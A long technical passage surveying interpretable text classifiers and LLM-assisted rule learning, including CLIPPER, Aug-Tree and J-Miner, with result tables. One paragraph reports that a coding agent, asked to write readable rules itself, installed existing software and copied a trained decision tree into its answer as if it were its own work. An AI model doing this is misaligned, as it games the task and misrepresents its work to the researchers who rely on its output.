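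DistilBERT scored higher than the best linear model on a random split of the cleaned articles. Verma then trained both on some subjects and tested them on others. This also reduced the share of fake articles from 46% to 12%, which by itself lowers F1, so Verma repeated the test with the original share restored:

| Test articles | F1 of the best linear model | F1 of DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.0 | 99.9 |
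| New subjects | 80.7 | 25.9 |
| New subjects, original share of fake articles | 94.3 | 68.9 |

On the new subjects, DistilBERT labelled almost everything as fake. It did much worse than the linear model, which would be hard to explain if its extra 0.9 points on the random split had come from judging truth better. Verma concludes that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to learn the publishers' styles more precisely. The result held in all five training runs, which all used the same type of neural network and the same training recipe.

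The usual checks did not reveal the problem. DistilBERT had an F1 above 99.9 on held-out articles on the training subjects, and testing on later articles made little difference to either model because publishers' styles had hardly changed. Reading the linear model's word list would have revealed the problem before anyone tested the model on new subjects, because *getty* clearly has nothing to do with whether a story is true.

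Readable models can also rely on artefacts. Verma trained the models on the whole collection and tested them on short political statements checked by the website PolitiFact. All of them were less accurate than labelling every statement true, which would have been right 56.4% of the time. The statements averaged 18 words and the articles 415, so the difference in length may explain some of the failure.

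A decision tree can also split on words that are artefacts of the data. On a second dataset of text messages, the influential words that Hossen and colleagues list include *jada*, *stylish*, *silent*, *loveable* and *overtime*. These words probably come from a few messages that appear many times in the data, rather than from any general feature of spam. A reader of the list can search for those messages and remove the copies before retraining either model.

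A word model cannot reveal every artefact, because a neural network may also use punctuation, layout or word order. Verma's DistilBERT, for example, received punctuation and numbers that the linear model did not. Testing both models on texts from another source helps even when nobody can name the artefact, because it shows whether the neural model keeps its lead. The Gemma detector built by Dugan and colleagues kept only 3.2 points of its 20.1-point lead over the linguistic model, so most of that lead was specific to the original collection.

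## Making rule models more accurate with language models

A developer can use a language model's knowledge of English to improve a rule model in two ways. The language model can help write the rules, which an ordinary program then applies without the language model. Or the rules can contain questions that the language model must answer for each new text.

Suppose a company wants to find complaints in its customers' emails. The rule "contains *refund*" is of the first kind. Anyone can check whether it applies and predict what it will do on a new email, including its mistakes. It misses "I want my money back" and wrongly matches "no refund needed, thanks". The rule "the writer sounds disappointed" is of the second kind. It is just as short and handles both emails better, but its answer comes from a neural network. A reader can see that the model answered yes to an email without knowing which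 words led to that answer, or whether a polite or sarcastic email would get the same one.

In the extreme case, a tree could consist of the single question "is this email a complaint?", answered by a language model. This tree would have two leaves, a depth of 1 and the full accuracy of the language model, but it would explain nothing about how the email was classified. The number of leaves and questions is therefore a poor measure of interpretability unless a person can work out the answer to each question in the same way as the model. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues give the example of text patterns that METR used in August 2026 to sort AI agents' messages, and anyone can check these patterns.

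### Widening a word test

An early way of using a language model and then removing it was to widen the questions in a decision tree. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, called their method Aug-Tree. It grows each question as follows:

1. CART picks the word or two-word phrase that best separates the labels, such as *dull*.
2. A prompt to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, requests 100 phrases very similar to it.
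3. The program adds the phrases one at a time and drops any that make the split worse on the training texts.
4. The finished question is whether a text contains any phrase on the list.

For *dull*, the surviving phrases included *dreary*, *lifeless* and *drab*, so one question could replace several. Out of an average of 83 different suggestions per question, fewer than one (0.8) passed the check in step 3.

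Singh and colleagues scored the trees by the probability that a tree ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Dataset | ID3 | CART | Aug-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in tweets | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.680 |
| Financial news | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.589 | 0.599 | 0.622 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.673 |

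The wider questions helped on all four datasets, but the trees remained weak because small trees lack more than synonyms. On the two film review datasets, Aug-Tree's accuracy was 61.3% and 57.1%, compared with 87.5% and 92.4% for a fine-tuned BERT.

*Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work, also checked whether the lists made sense to people. Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original phrase. Their ratings averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for randomly paired phrases.

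### A scorecard built from embeddings

Singh and colleagues had more success with a linear model, Aug-Linear. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent pieces of text. The program runs each word or short phrase of a text through BERT separately, adds up the embeddings and fits a linear model to the total. Because the model only multiplies and adds, the effect of each phrase comes down to a single number:

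```
weight of a phrase = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + ... + w_d × e_d
```

Here *e*₁ to *e_d* are the numbers in the phrase's embedding and *w*₁ to *w_d* are the weights the linear model learned. The program can calculate this once for every phrase in the training texts and store the results as an ordinary scorecard over phrases, which then runs without BERT. In one such scorecard, *not* and *bad* both have negative weights, but *not bad* has a positive one.

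| Dataset | Ordinary phrase scorecard | Aug-Linear | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |

On average, Aug-Linear closed a little under half of the gap between the ordinary scorecard and BERT. The gain depended on first fine-tuning BERT on each dataset. With embeddings from BERT before fine-tuning, Aug-Linear averaged 78.0% accuracy, below the ordinary scorecard's 83.0%.

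The drawback of Aug-Linear is its size. A version with three-word phrases has roughly 100,000 weights, far too many to be simulatable. It can still replace a neural classifier on some texts. When Aug-Linear labelled the half of the texts on which its confidence was highest and BERT labelled the rest, average accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

### CLIPPER: one rule at a time

CLIPPER, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses a language model to write complete rules. It is a modified version of SLIPPER, William Cohen and Yoram Singer's 1999 rule learner, which finds each rule by searching through combinations of simple tests. Both use boosting, a training method that adds one rule at a time and gives more weight to the texts that the existing rules get wrong.

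Every rule is evidence for the same label, normally the rarer one, which is called positive here. A default score, usually below zero, stands for the evidence against it. Training works as follows:

1. Give all the training texts equal weight, set the default score and reweight the texts to allow for it.
2. Draw up to 100 texts at random, favouring those with more weight, and put them in a prompt that requests one rule.
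3. Apply the proposed rule to every training text. Let *p* be the total weight of the positive texts it matches and *q* the total weight of the negative ones.
4. Keep the rule if √*p* − √*q* is greater than the difference between √*P* and √*Q*, where *P* and *Q* are the total weights of all positive and all negative texts. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default score.
5. Reweight the texts and go back to step 2.

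A rule that passes the check receives the weight

```
α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)),   where ε = 1 / (2n)
```

and *n* is the number of training texts. The small term ε keeps the weight finite when a rule matches no negative texts. The default score uses the same formula with *P* and *Q* in place of *p* and *q*. To reweight the texts, the program multiplies the weight of each matched positive text by e^(−α) and that of each matched negative text by e^α, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

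Suppose 300 of 1,000 training emails are complaints. The default score is ½ ln(0.3005 / 0.7005) = −0.42, and the first reweighting splits the total weight equally between complaints and other emails. The language model generates the candidate rule "contains *refund*", which matches 120 complaints and 14 other emails, so *p* is 0.20, *q* is 0.01 and α is ½ ln(0.2005 / 0.0105) = 1.47. The rule passes the check because √*p* − √*q* is 0.35 and the threshold is 0. An email that matches only this rule scores −0.42 + 1.47 = 1.05, and CLIPPER labels it a complaint because the score is above 0.

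Before rescaling, the weights of the 14 wrongly matched emails rise by a factor of 4.4, while those of the 120 correctly matched ones fall to less than a quarter of their previous values. Rescaling then raises the weight of every unmatched email by 14%. The next prompt is therefore more likely to contain the first rule's mistakes and the complaints it missed, such as "I want my money back".

The finished model is a scorecard whose features are rules, and it needs no language model to label a text. CLIPPER chooses how many rounds to run, with a minimum of two, by testing SLIPPER on held-out parts of the training data. This takes less compute than testing CLIPPER.

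#### The prompt and the check

Kumar and colleagues prompt the language model to act as "a concise, careful Python programmer writing a single classification rule" and to write a short Python function with one if-statement whose tests must all hold. The rule should pick out a large group of mostly positive examples and leave the rest to later rounds. Asking for a single rule in this way lowered the error (the share of examples labelled wrongly) by 1.0 percentage points on ten tabular datasets used to develop the method.

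The check on all the training data matters because the language model sees only a sample and is poor at counting. Increasing the sample from 100 examples to 200 or 400 made the development results slightly worse, and the language model miscounted on long samples. In CLIPPER, the language model suggests tests that might be useful, and ordinary code does the counting.

Proposing rules one at a time mattered more than boosting. On seven tabular datasets with 1,200 training examples, prompting for a complete classifier gave an error of 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for CLIPPER. A simpler loop, which removes the examples each new rule covers and then asks for another rule, had an error of 22.5%, almost as low as with boosting.

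### CLIPPER's results on text

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two spam datasets and three datasets of single sentences from reviews. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. In one version, the rules could test only whether words occurred, as in SLIPPER. With 50 training texts, its average error over the five datasets was 29.3%, compared with 34.2% for SLIPPER. With 750 texts, its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER.

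Another version could also use regular expressions, which are patterns that match sequences of characters and so can take account of word order, numbers and punctuation. Its average error was 28.2% with 50 training texts and 14.8% with 750. Here are the results with 750 texts, alongside HS-Tree, a decision tree over weighted word counts that was the best of the other methods at this size:

| Dataset | CLIPPER, raw text | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
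|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube comment spam | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Average | 14.8% | 26.0% | 21.3% |

The averages make SLIPPER look somewhat worse than it usually was. On YouTube spam, its error rose from 26.7% with 50 training texts to 34.0% with 750, and HS-Tree beat CLIPPER there. Without that dataset, CLIPPER's average lead over SLIPPER shrinks from 11.2 to 7.7 points. The lead is still about 10 points on all three sets of reviews. Most of it must come from the choice of words, because regular expressions lowered CLIPPER's average error by only 1.6 points.

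#### Knowledge of language or of the benchmark

The language model could have seen these five public datasets during training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a dataset whose labels appeared after the model's training cutoff. It contains 1,138 abstracts of economics papers on inflation, and the task is to decide whether each paper uses machine learning or other AI methods. About 21% do, so always answering no gives an error of about 21%.

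| Training abstracts | CLIPPER, raw text | CLIPPER, word tests | SLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 17.7% |
| 400 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| 750 | 6.9% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

CLIPPER with regular expressions had the lowest error at every size, and it cannot have memorised the labels. But its lead over SLIPPER at 750 abstracts was only 1.5 points, and CLIPPER fell behind when it used word tests alone. This task may suit SLIPPER better than sentiment does, since papers that use machine learning tend to name their methods. Memorised benchmark texts could also have inflated the gains on the other five datasets, and one new dataset is not enough to tell.

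A different experiment suggests that background knowledge does help. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in their tabular datasets with meaningless codes, so that *age* became something like *a01*, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Background knowledge is most useful when there are few training examples. On a harder task, choosing which of 55 medical calculators to use for a patient's notes, CLIPPER was right on 23.9% of notes and SLIPPER on 18.6% after training on 220 notes. After training on 3,302 notes, SLIPPER was right on 30.9% and CLIPPER on 28.5%.

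#### Comparison with RuleChef and neural models

RuleChef, another 2026 system, also has a language model write rules from labelled examples, but it first writes a small set and then revises it to fix mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on questions from bank customers, sorted into five types such as card arrival and exchange rates. Both systems used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and CLIPPER could also check how much of the training data a possible rule would match. With 200 training questions, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. CLIPPER did better in all 50 runs, by an average of 29.7 points.

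RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the test questions, and the rest received the most common label. This usually happened because its revisions replaced the original rules with one broad pattern for each type of question. This supports CLIPPER's approach of keeping earlier rules and adding new ones for what they miss. RuleChef's reported results used a different language model, Kimi K2, so it may do better with that model than it did here.

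Neither the main experiments nor the appendix compares CLIPPER with a neural classifier. The results show that a language model can write better rules than a search over words finds, but they don't show how much of the accuracy gap between rule models and neural classifiers those rules close. Measuring that would take a fair comparison with a fine-tuned network.

#### How readable the rules are

On tabular data, the median CLIPPER model had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of training data. One version's models had from 1 to 74 rules. Kumar and colleagues did not report rule counts for the five text datasets. Rule counts also understate how much there is to read, because each rule can contain several tests or a complicated pattern. In a related experiment, CLIPPER wrote rules to extract values such as age and weight from medical notes, and the rules for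 a single value had a median length of 81.5 lines of code.

Readers also may not be able to tell where readable rules came from. Kumar and colleagues gave general-purpose coding agents the whole task of writing a readable classifier for tabular data. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model installed existing machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree into its answer as if-then rules. After the researchers forbade this, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules were as readable as any others, but they were no evidence that the model could write such rules itself.

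### Tsetlin machines with added words

A Tsetlin machine is a rule learner in which many rules vote for or against each label. Each rule lists words that must or must not occur in the text. During training, each rule has a counter for every word, which moves up or down depending on whether the rule helped. The rule includes a word once its counter passes the halfway mark. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* describes a way to give these rules a larger vocabulary.

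First, GPT-4o lists reasons for each label, such as "positive because of the plot", and writes 200 example texts for each reason. The examples start with short, typical sentences and become more varied. A simplified Tsetlin machine learns to recognise the reasons, and the words it relies on most for each reason form a group. The group for a good film's plot includes *story*, *twist* and *engaging*. The program then runs each real text through this machine and adds the words from the matching groups to the text's features. Finally, an ordinary Tsetlin machine learns from the texts with these added words, and it labels new texts without using GPT-4o.

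| Dataset | Tsetlin machine | With added words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 8 topics (R8) | 96.2% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| News, 4 topics (AG News) | 88.3% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| News, 52 topics (R52) | 84.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.6% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 75.6% | 85.2% | 94.0% |

With the added words, the rules matched BERT on two sets of news stories and halved the gap on single sentences. But the source of the gain is uncertain, because the figures for the plain Tsetlin machine and BERT come from earlier papers and the researchers did not test the parts of their method separately.

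The added words also make the rules harder to trust, because a rule that requires *plot* can match a text that doesn't contain the word. In one example, "A crazy ride with a twisted ending" gains the words *plot*, *twist*, *engaging*, *storyline* and *writing*. In another, "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gains *immune*, *suppression* and *evasion*, and the model links it to the way cancers evade the immune system. The paper counts this as a corrected mistake, although no immunosuppression was found.

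To find out why a text gained a word, a reader has to go back to the first machine, which has 150 rules for each reason. Even four reasons mean 600 rules, so nobody could work through the whole model by hand, although every step can be inspected.

### Rules that only a language model can apply

The rules in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* are written in ordinary English. One predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if they are discharged while the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. It makes an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. A list of words could not determine whether a patient's disease is unstable, so applying the rule to a patient's notes requires a language model.

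The rulebook starts empty. When a rule matches a text with a different label, a language model suggests exceptions and rewrites the rule. When no rule matches a text that needs one, the language model drafts a new rule. The program stores each rule's answers on a set of validation texts, so it can test combinations of rules without calling the language model again. It then searches for a small group of rules that score well together, with a penalty for every extra rule.

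The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages the F1 of each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The large model is OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and the small one is Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Large model alone | Large model with rulebook | Small model fine-tuned on labels | Small model trained using the rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a contract support a statement? | 74.3 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
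| Did reviewers' comments lead to acceptance? | 78.9 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Will a patient return to hospital? | 51.7 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The rulebook improved the large model's answers on all three tasks, but fine-tuning a much smaller model on the labels worked better. The best results came from a small model that first learned from the large model's rule-based reasoning and then improved through trial and error. That model no longer has the rulebook in its prompt, so the rulebook is a description of a neural classifier rather than the classifier itself, and its fidelity to the model matters as well as its accuracy.

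The effect of a rulebook also depends on which model applies it. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored lower with a rulebook than without one on two of the three tasks, dropping from 66.8 to 64.0 on contracts and from 70.7 to 68.1 on peer reviews. Replacing the language model that applies a rule like "the writer sounds disappointed" can change the classifier's output even if the rules stay the same, which doesn't happen with a keyword rule like "contains *refund*".

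### Trees without readable questions

A decision tree can also use a neural network's numbers directly. In *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling*, Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024) trained trees to write stories one word at a time. Their program represents each word's meaning as a list of 100 numbers, then averages the lists, giving recent words more weight. The trees test whether particular numbers in this average exceed a threshold, and together they predict the next word's list. The program adds the word whose list is closest to the prediction, then repeats the process.

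With about 300,000 nodes in total, the trees generated simple children's stories that GPT-4 rated 7.9 out of 10 for grammar. A neural language model with one million parameters scored 4.4, and one with 33 million scored 7.8. On four kinds of reasoning question, similar trees averaged 63.2% accuracy when they received GPT-2's representations of separate words and 77.4% when they received its output after processing the whole text.

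But a typical question in such a tree is whether the 37th number is at least 0.2. A reader can't answer that from the text, and the answer has no obvious meaning. Gan and colleagues still describe the trees as interpretable because they can display the word most relevant to each question. That word only approximately describes the numerical test, whereas an ID3 tree tests for the word itself.

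## Extracting small rule sets from a neural classifier

Rule extraction starts from an existing neural classifier and produces a small rule model that imitates it. The basic procedure works even if nobody can look inside the classifier:

1. Collect texts like those the classifier will handle. They do not need correct labels.
2. Run the classifier on the texts and record its labels.
3. Fit a tree, rule set or scorecard to those labels.
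4. Measure fidelity on texts left out of step 3.

The classifier supplies the labels, so the rules can be fitted to far more texts than people have labelled. The rules should also reproduce the classifier's mistakes, because the aim is to find out what it responds to. Suppose a classifier labels positive reviews of horror films as negative because they mention *blood*. Rules fitted to the correct labels would probably ignore *blood*, but extracted rules should include it.

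For the same reason, extracted rules can be a poor replacement for the classifier. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear model to a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network itself. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%, so it was a better readable model for predicting costs than the one fitted to the network.

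High fidelity on a sample is also weaker than exact equivalence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that aim for agreement on a finite set of examples from methods that require agreement on every possible input. Exact equivalence can require an enormous tree, as with the 21-word majority vote. The survey also describes hybrids in which a readable model labels some inputs and a neural model labels the rest.

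### TREPAN and soft decision trees

TREPAN, the algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), tries to avoid chance splits low in the tree by generating extra examples and having the network label them. Each new example fits the answers already given on the path to that point in the tree. TREPAN draws random values for the other features, matching how often each value occurs in the training data. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.

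TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. It expands the leaf with the highest value of

```
share of examples that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)
```

A leaf that receives 40% of the examples with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it comes before one that receives 10% with 70% fidelity, which scores 0.03.

A single TREPAN question can ask whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. For example, "do at least two of *dull*, *tedious* and *slow* occur?" does the work of five single-word questions. One such question could express the whole 21-word majority vote. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions, since matching a network closely can take a very large tree. They tested TREPAN on predicting heart disease, finding two kinds of DNA sequence and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes:

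| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN was more accurate than C4.5 on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. It is less clear whether TREPAN's trees were easier to read. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions with a total of 36 conditions, while C4.5 needed 155 questions. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had fewer questions but more conditions overall.

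None of these tasks involved text, and TREPAN's way of generating examples works poorly for text. It draws each word feature separately, which produces a random collection of words, but a modern neural classifier needs words in a sensible order. Extraction from a text classifier therefore usually relies on real texts.

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree on targets that combine the correct labels with a neural network's predictions. At each question, the tree calculates a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the labels. Training adjusts all the weights together, instead of choosing one question at a time as ID3 does.

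Frosst and Hinton trained a soft decision tree of depth eight to classify images of handwritten digits. It reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels alone and 96.76% when also trained on a neural network's predictions, compared with 99.21% for the network itself. On a task of recognising letters from simple measurements, adding network predictions raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the networks' 95.9%. Frosst and Hinton reported accuracy but not fidelity, so their results show how much the predictions improved the tree but not how closely the tree reproduced them.

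The soft tree lacks the simple questions that make an ordinary tree readable. Each of its questions assigns a weight to every input, so for a digit image with 784 pixels, the eight questions on one path use 6,272 weights. People can view a question's weights as a picture, and the first question in a tree for the board game Connect 4 separated games played at the edges from games played in the centre. For text, each question would have a weight for every word in the vocabulary.

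Another option is to describe only the later part of the network. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, argued that standard algorithms such as CART and C4.5 cannot produce trees that are both small and accurate enough to imitate a network, except on very small problems. They instead fitted a tree to 8,192 numbers computed inside an image classifier. The 39-node tree had an error of 7.9%, compared with 6.8% for the classifier. The tree used 1,366 of the numbers, and when the researchers set the rest to zero, the classifier gave almost the same labels. This test supports the tree better than fidelity alone because it involved changing the network. However, the numbers were unnamed, so a reader could see which ones mattered but not what they represented.

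### How J-Miner names its variables

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also builds rules from a network's internal numbers, but it names each variable after a word. It starts with small language models fine-tuned to classify text, mainly Qwen3.5-0.8B.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, and after the last layer the model converts this list into a score for every token it could produce next. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer is called the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the logit lens often fails in earlier layers because they do not yet represent information in the form the final conversion requires.

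J-Miner uses a correction called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a small change in one layer's numbers would, on average, change the final layer's numbers for the current token and later ones. The averages form a table *J* for each layer, and the calculation is

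```
token scores = W × norm(J × h)
```

Here *h* is the list of numbers for a token, norm rescales the result, and *W* is the model's table for converting final numbers into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. The method can only identify concepts that fit in one token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

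J-Miner turns these scores into rules as follows:

1. **Read the words.** For every token of a text, take the three highest-scoring words at each of the classifier's last ten layers and pool them all into one set. Leave out words from the prompt and the names of the labels, such as *spam* and *toxic*.
2. **Make yes-or-no variables.** The variable *cash* is active if *cash* is in the set, whether or not it occurs in the text. Drop variables that are active in fewer than 3% of the training texts.
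3. **Rank the variables.** For each one, find the share of texts on which it is active among those the classifier labels positive, and the same share among those it labels negative. The difference between the two shares is the variable's gap.
4. **Fit the rules.** Take the 16 variables with the largest gaps. Fit either a scorecard or a rule of at most five conditions, joined by "and" and "or", to the classifier's labels.
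5. **Measure fidelity.** Fix the variables and rules, then test them on new texts.

Suppose *cash* is active in 80% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and 10% of the others, so its gap is 0.7. A rule that uses only *cash* matches the classifier on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 85%. In general, the best average that a rule using one variable can reach is ½ + gap/2, so ranking variables by gap puts the best single variables first.

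The ranking does not account for overlap between variables, so several top-ranked variables could carry the same information. This made little difference for pairs. The top two variables gave a mean fidelity of 81.1% on new texts, compared with 82.1% for the pairs that did best on the training texts.

### J-Miner compared with words

Gao and colleagues compared J-Miner with a baseline that uses ordinary word features. Both had the same training texts, classifier labels, ranking method, scorecard fitting and budget of 16 variables. The only difference was that a baseline variable recorded whether a word occurred in the text. These are the fidelities on six tasks with two labels:

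| Task | J-Miner, 1 variable | J-Miner, up to 5 conditions | J-Miner, 16 variables | Baseline, 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formal or informal | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
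| Mean | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

One internal variable did better on average than 16 words. The word baseline was barely useful for toxic comments, since always giving the classifier's most common label would have matched between 50.0% and 57.2% of its decisions. On spam, the word baseline was only 6 points behind, as expected for a task where a few words are enough to identify the label. A scorecard over internal variables needs only one variable to reach 90% fidelity on the spam training texts. Gao and colleagues proved that toxicity needs two variables and formality three.

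The sarcasm classifier was much harder to describe with a few variables. The 16-variable scorecard's predictions differed from the classifier's on a quarter of headlines, even though the classifier was 88.8% accurate. A scorecard four times as long, with 64 variables, increased fidelity to 82.8%.

J-Miner's advantage was much smaller on three tasks with more than two labels. It scored 66.0% against 65.3% for words on hate speech, and led by 1.3 and 4.6 points on two sets of voice assistant requests. But on four of the two-label tasks, it led by at least 11.5 points with each of six language models, so its success does not depend on one model.

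The six classifiers mislabelled 281 test texts. J-Miner's scorecards gave the same wrong label to 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for the word scorecards. Refitting its weights to the correct labels, while keeping its variables, lowered J-Miner's share only to 63.7%, so most of the information about these mistakes came from the choice of variables. J-Miner still failed to reproduce about a third of the mistakes, which makes it less reliable on the decisions that people are most likely to want explained.

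### The "soooo bad" example

The classifier labels one tweet in the sentiment data, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", as negative. J-Miner's active variables include *amazing*, *bad* and *worse*, although only *bad* occurs in the tweet.

The variable *amazing* has a positive weight. It became active at the word *soooo*, perhaps because people often stretch "so" like this before praise. The variables *bad* and *worse* have negative weights that outweigh it. The total score is −2.255, and the scorecard labels a tweet positive only if its score is above 0, so it agrees with the classifier.

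The five-condition rule gives the same answer for a different reason. It can give a positive label only if *bad* and *worse* are both inactive, and here both are active. The scorecard shows that the internal evidence was mixed, while the rule does not use the strength of each variable.

Both explanations are short but easy to misread. "*Amazing* is active" means that *amazing* was one of the three highest-scoring words for at least one token in at least one layer. It does not mean that the tweet contains *amazing* or says that anything is amazing, and "*amazing* is inactive" would not mean that the film was dull.

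### Limits of J-Miner's comparison

The word baseline shows only how well 16 words can imitate the classifier. With 32 words, the spam baseline reached 94.0%, and the baselines for tweets, film reviews and toxic comments were still between 57.3% and 74.7%. Suvanto's full-vocabulary scorecard reached 89.5% on IMDB, which suggests that words can do much better than the 69.8% baseline. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Suvanto's is accuracy rather than fidelity and came from 20,000 training reviews instead of 2,400.

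Even with equal budgets, one internal variable can respond to many words and their context, whereas each baseline variable detects one word. A closer comparison would let each word question include a list of synonyms, like the widened questions that Singh and colleagues added to decision trees.

J-Miner's scorecard summarises only the last step of the neural classifier's decision. Its variables come from the classifier's internal numbers, so using it also requires running the classifier. A person can add up 16 weights by hand but cannot work out from the text which variables are active, so the scorecard is not simulatable by the definition used for word rules.

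The names do not reliably indicate what activates the variables. On average, the named word appeared in the text for only 9.8% of activations, ranging from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only the activations without the named word, mean fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.6%. Using only the activations with the named word reduced it to 63.3%, below the ordinary word baseline.

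Readable names did not improve fidelity either. On four tasks, the ordinary logit lens had slightly higher fidelity than the Jacobian lens, 90.8% compared with 89.9%. But only 24 of the logit lens's 64 variables had complete English words as names, and the rest had fragments such as *pekt* or tokens from other scripts. With the Jacobian lens, 63 of 64 had complete English words. Unnamed features from sparse autoencoders had the highest fidelity of the three, at 91.7%. The Jacobian lens made the variables easier to discuss, but high fidelity is not evidence that their names are right.

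The variables might also reflect a decision the network has already made, rather than the evidence for it. To test this, Gao and colleagues used only layer 14, the earliest of the ten. Fidelity on tweets, film reviews and toxic comments fell by less than 2 points. When they read the label directly from that layer, at the position where the classifier gives its answer, it matched the final decision only 55% to 60% of the time. The variables were therefore informative before the final answer was readable at that position, but the network could already have formed an overall judgement in some other form.

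A second experiment shows that fidelity can rise while the explanation gets worse. Gao and colleagues trained a separate network with 33 million parameters, which they called a text reader, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text so that the scorecard could run without the original classifier. The text reader got an average of 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong and reproduced all 16 on only 18.4% of texts, yet mean fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%.

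When the reader's errors changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's label 86.1% of the time. On the "soooo bad" tweet, the reader dropped *amazing* and activated seven more negative variables, which changed the score from −2.255 to −8.782. The label stayed the same, but the mixed evidence disappeared. Training another version to match the classifier's decisions as well as its variables raised fidelity to 93.3% but lowered the share of texts with all 16 variables correct to 17.1%. The scorecard kept the same names and weights, but its inputs became less faithful to the original network.

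### Fidelity on different data

Gao and colleagues tested their rules on new texts from the same collections as the training texts. The rules' fidelity may drop if the data change, especially if the classifier reacts to something that was rare in the original texts.

Suppose extracted rules match a classifier on 95% of messages without a certain phrase but on none that contain it. If the phrase occurs in 1% of messages, overall fidelity is 0.99 × 95% = 94%. If the rules are then applied to messages of which 30% contain the phrase, fidelity falls to 0.7 × 95% = 67%. J-Miner's 3% threshold would remove any variable that was active only for that phrase in the original data, so someone reading the list of remaining variables would not see the problem.

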